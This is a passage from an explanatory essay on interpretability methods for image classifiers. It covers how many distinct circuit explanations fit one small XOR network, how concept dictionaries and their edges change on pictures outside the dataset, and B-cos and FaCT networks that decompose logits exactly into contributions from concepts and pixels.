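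Photographs also differ in many ways at once. Testing every combination of five concepts at ten strengths each would take 100,000 pictures, twice as many as in ImageNet's validation set, and most of the combinations would probably never occur in a dataset.

Far fewer pictures are enough if the concepts don't interact, because each concept's score then depends only on how much of that concept a picture contains. Plotting the score for "red" against the amount of red in many photographs would show how the output responds to red. The plot would also test the assumption. If photographs with the same amount of red get very different scores, red must interact with something else, as s did with t in the earlier example.

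Even a perfect plot would describe only how the output responds, and networks with different wiring can respond identically.

### Many explanations for one small network

Looking inside the network doesn't guarantee a single answer either. Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data can single out one set of parameters. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual tests of mechanistic explanations single out one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit.

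They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly by themselves. For each circuit, they looked for ways to interpret every unit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that were consistent with the unit's activations. They found 45,543 interpretations in total, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

A single unit can have two interpretations. A unit that adds two binary inputs has the value 0 if both are 0, 1 if one of them is 1, and 2 if both are 1. With a cutoff of 0.5 between "off" and "on", the unit is an OR gate, and with a cutoff of 1.5 it is an AND gate. If other units in the circuit already detect "both" and "neither", the next layer is consistent with either interpretation.

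Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and using interchange interventions to look for it in the network. They tried only two algorithms, and both matched the network perfectly, with 159 ways of mapping them onto its units. Requiring an explanation to pass intervention tests therefore didn't make it unique.

The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that started with algorithms. Training a network on several logic gates at once, up to four, reduced the number. Networks that learn more tasks may therefore have fewer alternative explanations, which is mildly encouraging for classifiers with a thousand classes.

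Their one experiment with images used a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. Its last layers, which had three units each, contained 3,209 valid circuits. Keeping everything below those layers and adding any one of these circuits gives a valid circuit for the whole network, so the whole network has at least that many.

Some of this variety comes from the tests. The researchers allowed only logic gates as interpretations, so OR and AND counted as different, even though "the unit adds its inputs" covers both. They also counted a circuit as perfect if it gave the right outputs on its own, even if the full network also uses other parts. They suggest a stricter standard that would require an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and justify whatever it leaves out. They don't show that only one explanation would meet this standard.

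Méloux and colleagues accept that tiny networks may not be representative, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks should show why. Vi-CD's circuits for a single class in a vision transformer also varied. Certifying a circuit as stable wouldn't rule out a different circuit that fits just as well.

Perhaps an explanation doesn't have to be unique. Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic view that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict or control the network. They point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions.

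This works as long as the alternatives agree on whatever the user needs to know. The wheel-only and windscreen-only circuits for the capped car detector don't agree on which unit the detector needs. An engineer who trusts the wheel-only circuit and disables the wheel unit will find that the detector still fires. It would be safer to rely on what the alternatives have in common. If a unit appears in all 85 of the XOR circuits, the network can't compute XOR without it, whichever explanation is right.

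Gauderis and colleagues would choose the most concise explanation that is faithful enough. Méloux and colleagues doubt that this criterion is sufficient, because it could mean rejecting a completely different explanation for having one extra node. In their experiments, simplicity didn't single out one explanation.

Practical needs have also changed research on language models. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reported in December that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted substantially from its earlier focus on fully decomposing networks towards work with nearer-term uses in AI safety.

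### Pictures outside the dataset

Gauderis and colleagues treat faithfulness as relative to a set of inputs. Users can measure errors only on the pictures that matter for their task and accept a rougher account elsewhere. This is reasonable if they say which pictures they chose, but an account tested on ImageNet photographs then comes with no guarantee for sketches or X-rays.

A concept dictionary may not suit new kinds of pictures. Suppose a layer's activations for photographs are close to (4, 1), and the dictionary contains only the direction (1, 0). The reconstruction is (4, 0), with a relative error of 0.24. If a sketch produces (1, 4), the reconstruction is (1, 0) and the relative error is 0.97. The network may still classify the sketch correctly, but the concept graph omits almost everything the network uses to do so.

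The edges can change even when the dictionary fits. In the earlier example, where the projection onto a concept was ReLU(red + round − 1), both edges were positive. In a picture with 0.5 units of red and 0.4 of round, the sum never exceeds 1, so both edges are zero. An average edge strength therefore depends on the pictures as well as the network. The formula holds for both pictures, because the weights don't change from one dataset to another. But the names researchers give to units may not fit a new dataset. A unit they called "red plumage" after looking at birds might also respond to red cars.

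A faithful account should also reproduce the network's mistakes on unfamiliar pictures. Anani and colleagues' certified circuits did not do this on ImageNet-A. To test a concept graph, researchers could take its edges from ordinary photographs, use them to predict the effect of removing each concept from sketches, and then measure the real effects.

### Networks that contain their own explanation

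Another approach is to design a network so that its explanation is part of the computation. Böhle (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, replaced the usual weighted sum and ReLU with a different operation:

$$\text{output} = (\hat w \cdot x)\,\lvert \cos(x, \hat w)\rvert^{B-1}$$

Here ŵ is the unit's list of weights, scaled to length 1, and x is its input. The cosine measures how closely their directions match, and B sets how strongly a poor match reduces the output. With B = 2, weights (1, 0) and input (3, 4), the weighted sum is 3 and the cosine is 0.6, so the output is 1.8. For the input (3, 0), the cosine is 1 and the output is 3. Training therefore pushes the weights towards the patterns that matter for the task, which makes the resulting heatmaps easier to interpret.

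For any one input, the cosine is a fixed number that can be multiplied into the weights. In the example, the unit acts as a weighted sum with weights (0.6, 0). Every layer can be rewritten this way, and multiplying the layers together gives a single table of weights that converts that picture's pixels into the logits exactly. Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, extended the design to transformers and reported accuracy on ImageNet similar to that of conventional networks.

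These weights show where the evidence is in one picture but not which concepts the network uses. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) therefore inserts a sparse autoencoder into trained B-cos networks. The later layers receive only the autoencoder's reconstruction, so it contains everything they use, whereas the concept graphs described earlier can miss something. The encoder has no added constants, so each logit is an exact sum of contributions from concepts, and each concept's activation is an exact sum of contributions from pixels. The same method gives the contributions of concepts in one layer to concepts in a later layer.

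In one picture of a school bus, a "yellow" concept contributed 4.3% of the logit. In another example, the network misclassified basketball as volleyball. Concepts for balls, jerseys and limbs contributed to both the basketball and volleyball logits, and a heatmap couldn't have shown these shared contributions.

The autoencoder lowered ImageNet accuracy by less than 3% compared with the original B-cos networks. The total drop in accuracy from a conventional network also includes any accuracy lost by using the B-cos design.

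Parchami-Araghi and colleagues measured whether a concept responds to similar things in different pictures, using features from DINOv2, a separate vision model. They averaged these features over the pixels that activated the concept, compared the averages between pictures, and subtracted the score of a random concept. The FaCT concepts scored 0.37, against 0.09 for the channels of a B-cos network. Volunteers in a 38-person study also found the concepts much easier to interpret than the channels. Showing them which pixels activated a concept raised their ratings of early-layer concepts by about half a point out of five.

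Deleting concepts in order of their contribution lowered the logit faster than deleting them in the order ranked by other attribution methods. In one layer, accuracy collapsed after just a few concepts were removed, which contributed to every decision. Even with those concepts left in place, the contribution ranking did better than the others. As in other deletion tests, the scores and the test share a baseline of zero.

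Contributions can add up exactly to the output without each one equaling the effect of removing that part. The B-cos unit above assigns 1.8 to the first input and 0 to the second, but setting the second input to zero improves the match and raises the output from 1.8 to 3. Integrated gradients from zero would assign 2.95 and −1.15, which also add up to 1.8. Requiring an exact sum therefore doesn't determine how to divide the total between the inputs. The division also changes with the picture because the weights do.

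The concepts also still need names. CLIP-Dissect, which labels them automatically, labeled the concept for limbs "flexible". Autoencoders can also learn different dictionaries from one training run to the next, so two versions of FaCT might divide the same logit among different concepts, even though the contributions add up exactly in both.
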